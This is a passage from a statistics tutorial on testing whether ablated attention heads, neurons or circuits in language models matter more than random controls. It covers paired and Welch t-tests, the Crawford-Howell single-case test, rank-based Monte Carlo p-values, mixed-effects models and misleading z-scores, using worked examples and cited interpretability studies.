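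For prompts 1 to 8, the differences are 0.6, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.45 and their squared deviations add up to 0.94. Their standard deviation is s_d = √(0.94/7) = 0.366, so the standard error is 0.366/√8 = 0.130. This gives t = 3.47 with 7 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.010. For a 95% interval, the researcher multiplies the standard error by 2.365, the value that |t| exceeds only 5% of the time with 7 degrees of freedom. The interval is 0.45 ± 2.365 × 0.130, or about 0.14 to 0.76.

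The effects of ablating the target and ablating a control both include the unmodified model's score on the prompt, so subtracting one effect from the other cancels that score. This leaves the difference between the model's score with the target ablated and its score with the control ablated.

Pairing usually helps because some prompts are more fragile than others. If the model barely knows an answer, ablating almost any head may lower its probability, whereas a very familiar fact may survive most ablations. The target's and controls' effects then rise and fall together, and subtracting removes the shared part. In symbols, if T is the target's effect on a prompt and C the controls' average effect,

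Var(T − C) = Var(T) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(T, C)

In the example, the variances are 0.211 and 0.023 and the covariance is 0.050 (a correlation of 0.72). The differences therefore have a variance of 0.134, compared with 0.234 if the covariance were zero.

Student's sleep data show the same thing. Ten patients took two drugs, and the extra hours of sleep had a standard deviation of 1.70 for one drug and 1.90 for the other. The differences between each patient's two results had a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with the roughly 2.55 expected if the two sets of results had been unrelated. Student attributed this to patients reacting similarly to both drugs. However, Zabell notes that each figure was an average of between three and six measurements, so the figures did not share one standard deviation for s to estimate. A researcher who averages several model answers per prompt should therefore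 generate the same number of answers for every prompt.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing when comparing two language models on the same questions, but pairing doesn't always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, and 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing, before any correction for multiple tests.

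### Separate samples and Welch's test

Pairing is impossible if the target and the controls ran on different prompts. The researcher then has two independent samples, with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and sizes n₁ and n₂. The usual choice is Welch's t-test:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

With a = s₁²/n₁ and b = s₂²/n₂, the degrees of freedom are approximately

(a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1))

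which is usually not a whole number. The null hypothesis is that the two populations have the same mean. The test assumes independent observations and roughly normal populations, but the populations can have different variances. This was the problem that Welch (1947) took up in *The Generalization of Students Problem When Several Different Population Variances Are Involved*.

The older two-sample t-test pools both samples to estimate one common variance, which can make its results very inaccurate when the sample sizes differ. Derrick, Toher and White (2016), in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust*, simulated samples from populations with equal means, so every significant result at the 5% threshold was a false positive. With 100 observations in one group and 5 in the other, and a standard deviation twice as large in the small group, the pooled test gave false positives 29.5% of the time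 and Welch's test 5.2%. When the large group had the larger standard deviation, the pooled test's rate fell to 0.1%, so it would have missed many real differences.

If the researcher in the example ignored which effects came from the same prompt, Welch's test would give t = 2.63 with about 8.5 degrees of freedom and p of about 0.03. The difference would still be 0.45, but the 95% interval would widen to between 0.06 and 0.84. This analysis would discard useful information, because the target and control effects were measured on the same prompts.

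Welch's test can also compare two groups of components. A researcher who thinks that a certain kind of head matters for a task could ablate 12 such heads and 50 others one at a time, then compare the two sets of means, with each head as one observation. The test needs at least two observations in each group, because with a single target head n₁ − 1 is zero and s₁ is undefined.

### Treating control draws as the sample

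Researchers usually test a single target head, and they often claim that it stands out from the model's other heads. The relevant sample for that claim is the ten control means, which range from −0.05 to 0.85 with a mean of 0.25. Their squared deviations sum to 0.72, so their standard deviation is √(0.72/9) = 0.283.

A common mistake is to run a one-sample test on these ten means with the target's 0.70 as the fixed number μ₀. The controls' mean is 0.45 below 0.70, so t = −0.45/(0.283/√10) = −5.03 with 9 degrees of freedom, and p is below 0.001. This result shows only that the average effect of heads like the controls is not 0.70. It doesn't show that the target is exceptional, because most heads differ from the average head.

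The result means little, because the same test would also count four of the ten randomly chosen control heads as exceptional. If the researcher treats control J as the target and compares its effect of 0.85 with those of the other nine controls, t is 10.0. Controls A, B and I each also differ significantly from the rest at the 5% threshold, A and B because their effects are unusually small.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with brain damage to a small group of healthy people. Minding the Brain (2012), a cognitive neuropsychologist's blog, explains that testing more healthy people gives a better estimate of their mean, but the researcher needs to know whether the patient's score would be unusual among them, which depends on how much their scores vary. CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* says the error is treating the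 patient's score as a constant with no variance.

The neuropsychologists John Crawford and David Howell popularised a better test in 1998, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, trace back to a statistics textbook for biologists. It is the pooled two-sample test with a group of one. Since one observation says nothing about scatter, the standard deviation comes from the controls alone. If y is the target's effect, and B controls have mean ȳ and standard deviation s, then

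t = (y − ȳ) / (s √(1 + 1/B))

with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of a single head, and 1/B accounts for the uncertainty in the controls' mean. The test assumes that the controls are a random sample from the population of interest and that their effects are roughly normal. Its null hypothesis is that the target is one more draw from that population. In the example,

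t = (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.283 × √1.1) = 1.52

with 9 degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.16.

The mistaken formula gives a t-statistic √(B + 1) times as large as the correct one, which is why it gave 5.03 instead of 1.52 with 10 controls. Suppose that the target is an ordinary head and that head effects are normally distributed. The mistaken test would still give a significant result about 51% of the time with 10 controls and about 84% of the time with 100, so adding controls to be more careful makes the error worse. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five methods for comparing a patient with controls. Three that looked different were equivalent and had "grossly inflated" rates of false positives, while the Crawford-Howell test kept the rate under control.

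Crawford and Garthwaite also found the test equivalent to a method based on a prediction interval, the range in which one new observation should fall. For a new control head, the 95% prediction interval is 0.25 ± 2.262 × 0.297, or about −0.42 to 0.92, which includes the target's 0.70. The 95% confidence interval for the average control effect is 0.05 to 0.45, which excludes 0.70. The mistaken test amounts to using the confidence interval when the claim requires the prediction interval.

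More controls would narrow the prediction interval only slightly. With an unlimited number of controls and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval's upper end would fall from 0.92 to 0.80, and the target's p-value would be 0.11. The remaining width comes from real differences between heads.

A t-test is nearly useless with very few controls. Two controls leave one degree of freedom, so t has to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. With only one control, as in Jung and colleagues' steering experiment, the standard deviation can't be computed.

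### What each result supports

The example has now produced four main results from the same data:

| Comparison | Unit of analysis | t | Degrees of freedom | Two-sided p | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target against zero | 8 prompts | 4.31 | 7 | 0.004 | Ablating the target does damage on prompts like these |
| Target against the average of the ten controls, paired | 8 prompts | 3.47 | 7 | 0.010 | The target does more damage than these ten heads do on average |
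| Control means against the fixed number 0.70 | 10 control draws | 5.03 | 9 | below 0.001 | The average head does not have an effect of 0.70 |
| Target against the spread of control means | 10 control draws | 1.52 | 9 | 0.16 | None: the target could be an ordinary draw from the same population |

These results are compatible because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The paired test treats the ten control heads as fixed and accounts for variation between prompts, whereas the Crawford-Howell test accounts for variation between heads. Heads vary so much in this model that a randomly chosen one could well have an effect of 0.70 or more, as control J did.

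A researcher who only wants to know whether ablating this head does more damage than ablating the ten control heads can report the paired result. But papers that compare a component with random controls usually make the stronger claim that the component is special within the network. A paired p-value of 0.010 does not support that claim, and neither would a much smaller p-value obtained by repeating the experiment on thousands of prompts.

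The Crawford-Howell p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the head is ordinary either. Rittmo and McIntosh prove that the test's one-sided p-value is also an estimate of the proportion of controls that would have a larger effect than the target. Here it is 0.08, so the best estimate under the test's assumptions is that about 8% of heads would do more damage. The head might still interest a researcher looking for candidates to study further.

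### Skewed effects

An ablation may barely affect a model's performance on most prompts but greatly damage it on a few. The effects then have a long right tail, so a normal distribution describes them poorly. Student conceded that the t-test was not strictly valid for such data, but thought that only very extreme departures from normality would cause serious error.

Zabell gives a formula that helps to explain what skew does. If μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean in the population, then the covariance between a sample's mean and its variance s² is

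μ₃/n

The sample mean and standard deviation are uncorrelated when the population is symmetric, but positively correlated when it has a long right tail, so samples with a low mean also tend to have a small standard deviation. If the effect has a long right tail, a sample with none of the badly damaged prompts gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. A sample with several of them has a high mean but also a large standard error, which keeps t small. As a result, when a t-test interval misses the true mean, it usually lies below it.

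The problem shrinks as the number of prompts grows, because the average of many independent effects is close to normal even if the effects are not. This does not help the Crawford-Howell test, because it compares a single head with the others, so the shape of the distribution matters however many controls there are. In the example, controls I and J stretch the distribution to the right, so the estimate that 8% of heads do more damage than the target may be too low. A p-value based only on the target's rank among the controls needs no assumption about shape, and is 0.18 here.

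A common alternative for the prompts is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher ranks the paired differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. If the target and the controls did equal damage, positive and negative differences would be equally likely at every size. In the example, only one of the eight differences is negative, and it ties for the smallest in size. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to the eight differences, only 6 give a result at least this lopsided in either direction, so p = 6/256, or 0.023. One very large difference can't dominate this test, because it counts only as the highest rank. However, the test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, not just that their mean is zero, so it can disagree with a test of the mean when the differences are skewed.

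*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates many kinds of evaluation data and recommends the signed-rank test for paired numerical scores on 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the observed data and recomputing the mean, did worse. With fewer than 100 items, nearly all the bootstrap methods Arawjo tried gave intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the eight prompts in the example.

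### Yes-or-no outcomes

If the measure is whether the model answers correctly, each prompt gives a yes or a no under each intervention. For paired data of this kind, the standard method is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the two interventions lead to different outcomes. Let b be the number of prompts that the model gets right with the control ablated and wrong with the target ablated, and let c be the number for which the reverse is true. If the two ablations are equally damaging, each of these b + c prompts is as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin. In large samples, the researcher can compare

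(b − c)² / (b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In small samples, the researcher can compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

In a separate example with 100 prompts, b is 12 and c is 3. On the other 85 prompts, the model is right both times or wrong both times, so they don't show which ablation does more damage. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 in 15 coin tosses is 0.035. This exact p-value tends to be too large because the possible results come in coarse steps. The mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.021.

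The p-value depends only on those 15 prompts, but the size of the effect depends on all 100. Accuracy is (12 − 3)/100, or 9 percentage points, lower with the target ablated than with the control ablated. A method by Bonett and Price, which did well in Arawjo's simulations, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points. With 10,000 prompts and the same 15 disagreements, the p-value would be the same, but the difference in accuracy would be only 0.09 percentage points.

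McNemar's test compares the target with one control. With ten controls, each prompt has one outcome for the target and ten for the controls, and a researcher who picks one control again relies on a single draw. A better approach is to compute the accuracy under each control across all prompts and treat the ten accuracies as the sample, or to fit a model that includes both prompts and controls.

Some outcomes cannot be measured on a single prompt. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, removed a direction associated with morality and measured the correlation between a language model's ratings of sentences and human ratings. In the middle layers of one model, the intervention reduced the correlation for moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. They marked the layers where a correlation changed significantly compared with both the unmodified model and a control task, which was rating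 the size of animals. A correlation is computed over a whole set of sentences, so it gives no per-sentence effects for a paired t-test. A researcher can instead resample the sentences many times, recompute the correlations under both conditions each time, and see how much their difference varies.

### Models with random effects for prompts and controls

The tests so far take either prompts or control draws as the sample, after averaging over the other. A mixed-effects model works on the full grid of effects and includes both. In its simplest form, the effect of ablating component j on prompt i is

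y_ij = μ + β T_j + P_i + C_j + e_ij

where T_j is 1 for the target and 0 for a control. The number μ is the average effect of a control, and β is the target's extra effect. P_i is how fragile prompt i is, C_j is how far component j departs from what is expected of its group, and e_ij is whatever is left. The model treats μ and β as fixed unknowns. P_i and C_j are random effects, which means that the researcher regards these prompts and components as draws from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. In the widely used R package lme4, the formula is effect ~ target + (1|prompt) + (1|component).

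Suppose every component runs on all n prompts and there are B controls. Let σ_C² be the variance of the component terms and σ_e² the variance of the remainder. The estimate of β then has variance

(σ_C² + σ_e²/n) × (1 + 1/B)

The prompt terms cancel, because every component ran on the same prompts. More prompts shrink σ_e²/n but leave σ_C² alone.

The variance of the control means, 0.08 in the example, estimates everything inside the first bracket. The standard error of β is therefore √(0.08 × 1.1), or 0.297, and t is 1.52 with 9 degrees of freedom. For one target and a complete grid, the mixed model gives the same result as the Crawford-Howell test, as long as the estimate of σ_C² is above zero.

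Leaving out the component term amounts to assuming that all 80 control effects are independent after accounting for prompts. The standard error then shrinks towards zero as the number of prompts grows, and ten control heads tested on a thousand prompts count as ten thousand independent observations of heads.

Leaving out the prompt term is a different mistake, and it usually makes the test less sensitive. In the study of six language models, Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with random effects for the subjects of the questions but not for the questions themselves. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error for a difference between two language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests. The six language models were fixed effects because the conclusions were only about those six. With only two conditions, this analysis is equivalent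 to the paired t-test. Random controls differ from the six language models because they stand in for other controls that the researcher might have drawn.

Mixed models are most useful when the simpler tests no longer fit, such as when some effects are missing from the grid, the researcher wants to adjust for each component's layer, or there are several targets. If a claim concerns a class of components, such as the features for single words that Cho, Wu and colleagues studied, the researcher can sample M members of the class as targets. The factor 1 + 1/B in the variance then becomes 1/M + 1/B, so with enough targets and controls the researcher can detect even a modest average difference between the classes.

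The model above also assumes that the remainder e_ij has the same variance for targets and controls. This assumption fails if, for example, the target head matters only for questions about geography. The effect of ablating it then varies more from prompt to prompt than a typical control's does, and the researcher should let β vary across prompts.

With few controls, the software may estimate the variance between components as exactly zero. It then treats all controls as interchangeable, often with at most a warning. Mandujano Reyes found this in a simulation with weakly related yes-or-no scores, where the fitted model did not reflect the grouping in the data. A researcher who fits such a model should therefore report the estimated variances along with β.

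### Effect sizes and intervals

A p-value combines the size of an effect with the amount of data. In the paired test,

t = (d̄/s_d) × √n

so the same t can come from a large difference on a few prompts or a tiny one on many. The example has a difference of 0.45 nats on 8 prompts and a p-value of 0.010. With the same scatter, a difference of 0.01 nats on 10,000 prompts would give a p-value of 0.006. The smaller p-value would belong to an effect 45 times as small.

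The most informative effect size is usually the plain difference in the units of the measure. A drop of 0.70 nats means that ablating the target multiplies the probability of the correct answer by e^−0.70, or about 0.50, on a typical prompt. Ablating an average control, which causes a drop of 0.25 nats, multiplies it by about 0.78. The interval for the difference, 0.14 to 0.76 nats, means that the correct answer is typically between 1.15 and 2.1 times as probable with a control ablated as with the target ablated.

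Researchers also report standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by a standard deviation. These are harder to interpret because they depend on which standard deviation is used. Dividing 0.45 by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 1.23, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the control means gives 1.59. The first figure would probably have been lower if the researcher had used one control instead of averaging ten, because averaging removes much of the controls' variation. Standardised effects are therefore nearly impossible to compare across studies unless researchers state which standard deviation they used.

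For a single target among controls, Rittmo and McIntosh recommend the version based on the controls' scatter, z_CC, with an interval. In the example, the 95% interval for z_CC runs from about 0.6 to 2.5. If control effects are roughly normal, between 0.6% and 27% of heads would do more damage than the target when ablated. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, that range is from about one head to nearly forty.

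## Ranking a target among many random controls

A t-test summarises the controls by their mean and standard deviation, which works well only if their effects are roughly normal. A researcher can avoid that assumption by ranking the target among the controls, in what statisticians call a Monte Carlo test. The researcher draws B control interventions at random, measures each one's mean effect on the same prompts as the target's, and counts the k controls whose effect is at least as large as the target's. The p-value is

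p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

As in the Crawford-Howell test, the null hypothesis is that the target is one more draw from the controls' population. In the invented example, B is 10 and only control J beats the target, so p = 2/11, or about 0.18. The Crawford-Howell test gives a one-sided p of 0.08.

Ranking a target requires many random controls because their effects can vary widely. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. They used 12 variants of a search method, each of which selected a set of 100 attention heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. In one experiment, they forced each set to attend either to the picture showing the correct answer or to a wrong picture, and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. The best of the 12 sets scored 0.173. Random sets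 with the same number of heads in each layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and the lowest p-value for any of the 12 sets was 0.14. An earlier study that steered such heads had used a single random set for comparison.

### Why the formula adds one

If the target is an ordinary draw from the same population as its B controls, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that at most k controls rank above it is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With ten controls, for example, an ordinary head has a 2/11 chance of ranking first or second. The formula adds 1 because the researcher ranks the target along with its controls.

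Without the added one, the formula would be k/B, which is 1/10 in the example. This seems the natural choice, since it is an unbiased estimate of the share of heads that would do more damage than the target. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why it is still wrong as a p-value. An estimate from a limited number of draws is sometimes too low by luck, and the researcher then rejects a null hypothesis that is true. With a significance threshold of α, k/B gives false positives at a rate of

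(⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1)

where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At the 5% threshold, this is 9.5% with 20 controls, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000.

The mistake does most harm when no control beats the target. Then k/B is zero, and no correction for multiple testing can raise it. Phipson and Smyth wrote for geneticists, who often test thousands of genes together. If geneticists test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has a real effect. A researcher who tested 30,000 sparse autoencoder features against 1,000 random controls each could expect the same.

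### The smallest possible p-value

Since k can't be negative, p can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The floor is 0.05 with 19 controls, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. In the invented example it is 1/11, or 0.09, so the experiment could not have given a significant result at the 5% level, however much damage the target did or however many prompts were used. Huang's p = 0.001 from 1,000 draws is the floor, reached because none of the random sets matched the target.

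Phipson and Smyth point out that the test is still valid with few controls, but real differences are easier to miss. Suppose a target does more damage than 98% of heads. With 19 controls, it must do more damage than all of them to reach p = 0.05, which happens only 68% of the time. With 99 controls, as many as four can do more damage than the target, and it will reach 0.05 about 95% of the time.

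A researcher who tests several targets needs more controls for each. In a second experiment, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each of their 12 sets of heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Ten of the sets had 20 random controls each. Several of those ten caused a larger fall than all 20 of their controls, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 controls. But with 12 tests, the correction they used requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so none of these ten sets could have met that standard. The other two sets had 250 controls each, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0040, and both met it.

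With this kind of correction, m tests need at least 20m − 1 controls each before a single target can reach significance at the 5% level. *Refit the Probe* (2026) had eight main tests, so it needed at least 159 controls for each. It used 500 random directions per test, and all eight results remained significant after correction.

Sometimes a network has too few possible controls to produce a small p-value. In GPT-2 small, a single target head has 143 possible replacements, so p can't go below 1/144, or 0.007. If the controls are limited to the 11 other heads in the target's layer, the smallest possible p is 1/12, or 0.083, so no head can reach significance at the 5% level.

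Drawing the same heads repeatedly doesn't lower the smallest valid p-value, although the formula can make it look as if it does. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 draws, with repeats, from the 143 other heads. A target that is no different from those heads has a 1 in 144 chance of having the largest effect in the model. If it does, none of the draws will beat it and the formula will give 1/1,001. A p-value of 0.001 would then turn up by chance about seven times as often as it should. With so few possible controls, the researcher should ablate each of them once.

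Sets of heads don't have this problem, because GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five. For cases in between, Phipson and Smyth recommend drawing without repeats, which also makes the test more sensitive. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (k + 1)/(B + 1) is exact when the draws have no repeats and don't include the target. If the draws can include repeats and the target, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than the exact one. Phipson and Smyth give an example with 252 possible arrangements of the data and 100 draws, none of which reaches the observed result. The formula gives 0.0099, and the exact value is 0.0080.

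### What the test assumes about the target and the controls

Under the null hypothesis, the target is equally likely to take any rank only if the way the researcher chose it does not favour a high rank. The researcher therefore must not choose the target for its effect on the prompts used in the test. Someone who ablates all 144 heads and then tests the strongest will always get a p-value of 1/144, even if the differences between heads are pure noise. The researcher can choose a head because its attention pattern looks relevant to the task, since under the null hypothesis the pattern is unrelated to the head's effect and the choice is as good as random.

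The controls have to be drawn at random from a population the researcher can describe, such as all sets of five heads with a given number in each layer. Ten heads picked by hand don't represent any such population. The p-value applies only to the population the controls were drawn from, so a head that stands out among all heads may not stand out among those in its own layer.

The components in a target set can also be related to one another in ways that randomly chosen components usually aren't. Phipson and Smyth caution geneticists against shuffling genes because this assumes that genes are independent, and they usually aren't. A similar problem can arise with attention heads. Suppose five heads perform the same function, so ablating any one of them has little effect. Ablating all five removes the function entirely, while ablating a random set of five will usually leave most of the heads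 for any given function intact. The target set could then rank first because its heads are redundant, even if their function is not the one the researcher has in mind.

### Comparing circuits with random circuits

A circuit is a set of connections in a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. The connections run from the input through attention heads and blocks of neurons to the output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits from earlier work. Two are synthetic and come from transformers compiled from short programs, so the true circuit is known. Researchers found the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a phrase that occurred earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit fills in the next variable name in the description of a Python function. The last two are in GPT-2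 small. One completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Shi and colleagues tested how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by disabling every connection outside it and measuring how far the task score moved from the full model's. They did the same with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit under test beats less than 90% of such random circuits. To reject it at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100, because a circuit that beats exactly 90% of random circuits has a 5.8% chance of beating 95 or more and a 2.4% chance of beating 96 or more.

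A circuit that beats all 100 random circuits gets a p-value of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, which is far below the Monte Carlo floor of 1/101. The two figures differ because the first tests the null hypothesis that the circuit is outside the top tenth, while the second tests the null hypothesis that it is an ordinary random circuit. The 90% threshold is fairly easy to meet, since 29 wins out of 29 are enough, whereas a 99% threshold would take 299 out of 299. The top-tenth test treats only the random circuits as a random sample, so researchers can use it on a circuit found by deliberate search.

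The result depends on the size of the random circuits. Larger ones are harder to outperform because they keep more of the model and are more likely to contain the whole circuit under test. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% the size of the model. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits 30% the size of the model.

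Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. When they drew the random circuits only from connections outside the circuit under test, all four discovered circuits passed. When they drew from the whole model, so that a random circuit could share connections with the one under test, the docstring circuit failed.

In this experiment, disabling the entire model oddly had less effect than disabling the circuit alone for the two GPT-2 circuits. This happened when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, but not when they were zeros. Replacing every activation with those from the altered prompt gives the model's normal output for that prompt, while replacing only some of them mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its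 quality.

A comparison with random circuits can also be too easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all 100 of its controls, so they all have the same p-value of 1/101, and the ranking can't separate the good circuits from the mediocre ones. A random set is probably so unlikely to include the connections a task needs that almost any circuit from a competent search would beat it.

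### Tests that a circuit passes by default

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. In each, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has a property a good circuit should have, and the circuit passes if the test doesn't reject that hypothesis.

The equivalence test records whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit does better with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The independence test removes the circuit and compares the scores of what remains with the full model's scores. The two sets of scores should be unrelated. The minimality test looks for connections that the circuit doesn't need by comparing the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one from a randomly added path.

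Such a test is easy to pass with little data. Under the paper's formula, a circuit that did worse than the full model on six prompts out of six would pass the equivalence test, with p = 0.051. In practice, all four discovered circuits failed the test, beating the full model on between 3% and 24% of prompts.

The independence results are harder to interpret. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669, while the docstring circuit and the circuit for the John and Mary task failed with p-values of 0.01, even though the measured dependence was 0.001 for all three. These values may not be comparable between tasks, but the induction circuit might have passed because the data were too noisy or too few to reveal a dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the null hypothesis. They also calculated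 the independence p-values without the add-one correction, and they report a value of 0.000 for the greater-than circuit.

Their summary of the results is easy to misread. The caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but a tick has to mean a pass. The synthetic circuits have ticks for equivalence although they perform exactly like the full models, and the appendix counts a retained null hypothesis as a pass in the independence test. Read this way, the results are:

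| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| John and Mary task | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that it passed, but the appendix reports that only the induction and synthetic circuits did, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections mattered more than random ones.

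### Z-scores and long tails

When the target's effect exceeds every control's, the p-value is at its floor and doesn't show how large the gap is. Researchers therefore often add a z-score, which measures the target's distance from the control mean in standard deviations of the control effects. Kadir and Sonntag report that their two successful sets lay 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random sets. Using the normal curve to convert such a z-score into a tiny p-value assumes that the control effects follow the curve far into the tail, where there are usually few or no draws to check it against.

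In the invented example, the target's z-score is 1.59. If the researcher had not drawn control J, the other nine controls would have had a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the z-score would have been 2.58. The normal curve would then have given a one-sided p-value of 0.005, while ranking would have given 1/10.

Long tails also occur in real networks. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied a code language model with 147,456 neurons. For each of 16 Python constructs, such as the "try" statement, Wilam set the 5% of neurons that responded most to it to zero, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens that the construct's grammar determines. By the end of the main training run, 14 of the 16 sets did more damage than the average random set of the same size, with a median difference of 0.40 nats.

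When Wilam ranked each construct's neurons against 320 random sets, only 8 of the 16 constructs ranked above every random set. Each of these eight has a p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003, which stays just under 0.05 when multiplied by 16 to correct for the number of tests (16/321 = 0.0498). At the earliest of the three training stages tested, 12 constructs ranked above the average random set, but only 2 ranked above all of them.

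A few of the random sets did far more damage than the rest because they included neurons that the model relies on heavily. The standard deviation of the damage kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it never settled on a value that could serve as a unit. This could happen if the worst damage requires losing several important neurons together. A random 5% of neurons has a 1 in 20 chance of including any particular neuron but only a 1 in 400 chance of including any particular pair, so worse combinations would keep appearing with more draws.

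A few very damaging random sets can change the target's z-score much more than its rank-based p-value. Suppose that most random sets raise a model's loss by about 0.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but 1 in 100 raises it by 5 nats. The target raises it by 0.6 nats. The first 20 random sets will probably include none of the very damaging ones, so the target's z-score will be about 10, and its p-value under a normal distribution will be practically zero. A sample of 320 will include about three, which increase the standard deviation to 0.47, reduce the z-score to about 1 and raise the p-value to 0.17. Ranking the target gives p-values of 1/21 with 20 random sets and 4/321 with 320, and the second is close to the true 1% of random sets that raise the loss more than the target does.

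A few very low-scoring controls can inflate the standard deviation and make a good target look ordinary. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit of six attention heads in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. With only those six heads active, the network scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 200 random sets of six heads, the mean score was 0.869 and the standard deviation was 0.125, so the circuit's z-score is only 0.67 and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.25. But only 8 of the 200 sets did as well as the circuit, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. The standard deviation is large mostly because some random sets scored very badly, a few of them below 0.65, and those low scores don't affect how many sets could reach 0.953. The researchers reported the circuit's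 percentile and chose not to report a z-test.

Z-scores are also hard to compare with one another. Li and Janson compared circuits that they had optimised for the John and Mary task with random circuits of 400 to 500 connections, out of 32,491 in the model. They did this for four ways of disabling the remaining connections. One of these, counterfactual ablation, takes the replacement activations from a prompt that differs only in the names. Lower loss is better:

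| Ablation | Mean loss of random circuits | Loss of optimised circuit | Difference | Standard deviation of random circuits | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 4.265 | 0.200 | −21 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 4.748 | 0.085 | −56 |
| Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 4.073 | 0.049 | −82 |
| Best constant | 2.723 | 0.176 | 2.547 | 0.024 | −101 |

The method with the most extreme z-score has the smallest difference in loss. Its z-score is nearly five times that of mean ablation only because its random circuits vary so little. Li and Janson doubt that differences between z-scores of this size are meaningful. Under a normal distribution, a z-score of −101 would correspond to a probability with more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point, and no feasible number of random circuits could confirm a probability that small. Their summary gives only means and standard deviations,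 so readers cannot tell whether the losses have a long tail. The random circuits contain little more than 1% of the model's connections, and nearly all of them are probably about equally bad at the task. The losses alone clearly show that the optimised circuits are much better.

A researcher can report the target's effect alongside the largest control effect and a few percentiles of the other control effects, all in the original units, instead of a z-score. When the heads in Kadir and Sonntag's two successful sets could not attend to the image, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12, compared with an average of almost zero for the random sets.

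## What a small number of prompts can show

A ranking of an ablation's effect against a thousand random controls can still be unreliable if the researcher measured every effect on the same eight prompts, because another eight might have produced a different ranking. Eight prompts provide stronger evidence when the effect varies little from one prompt to the next and when the prompts are independent of one another.

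### What counts as one observation

The tests described so far assume that the observations are independent samples from the population the claim covers. Prompts often violate this assumption because researchers write one template, such as "[Name] and [Name] went to the store", and fill it with different names. Any quirk of the template then affects every prompt made from it. If its word order happens to make the model rely heavily on the target head, a hundred such prompts will all show a large effect, but their agreement is not evidence that the head matters as much in other sentences.

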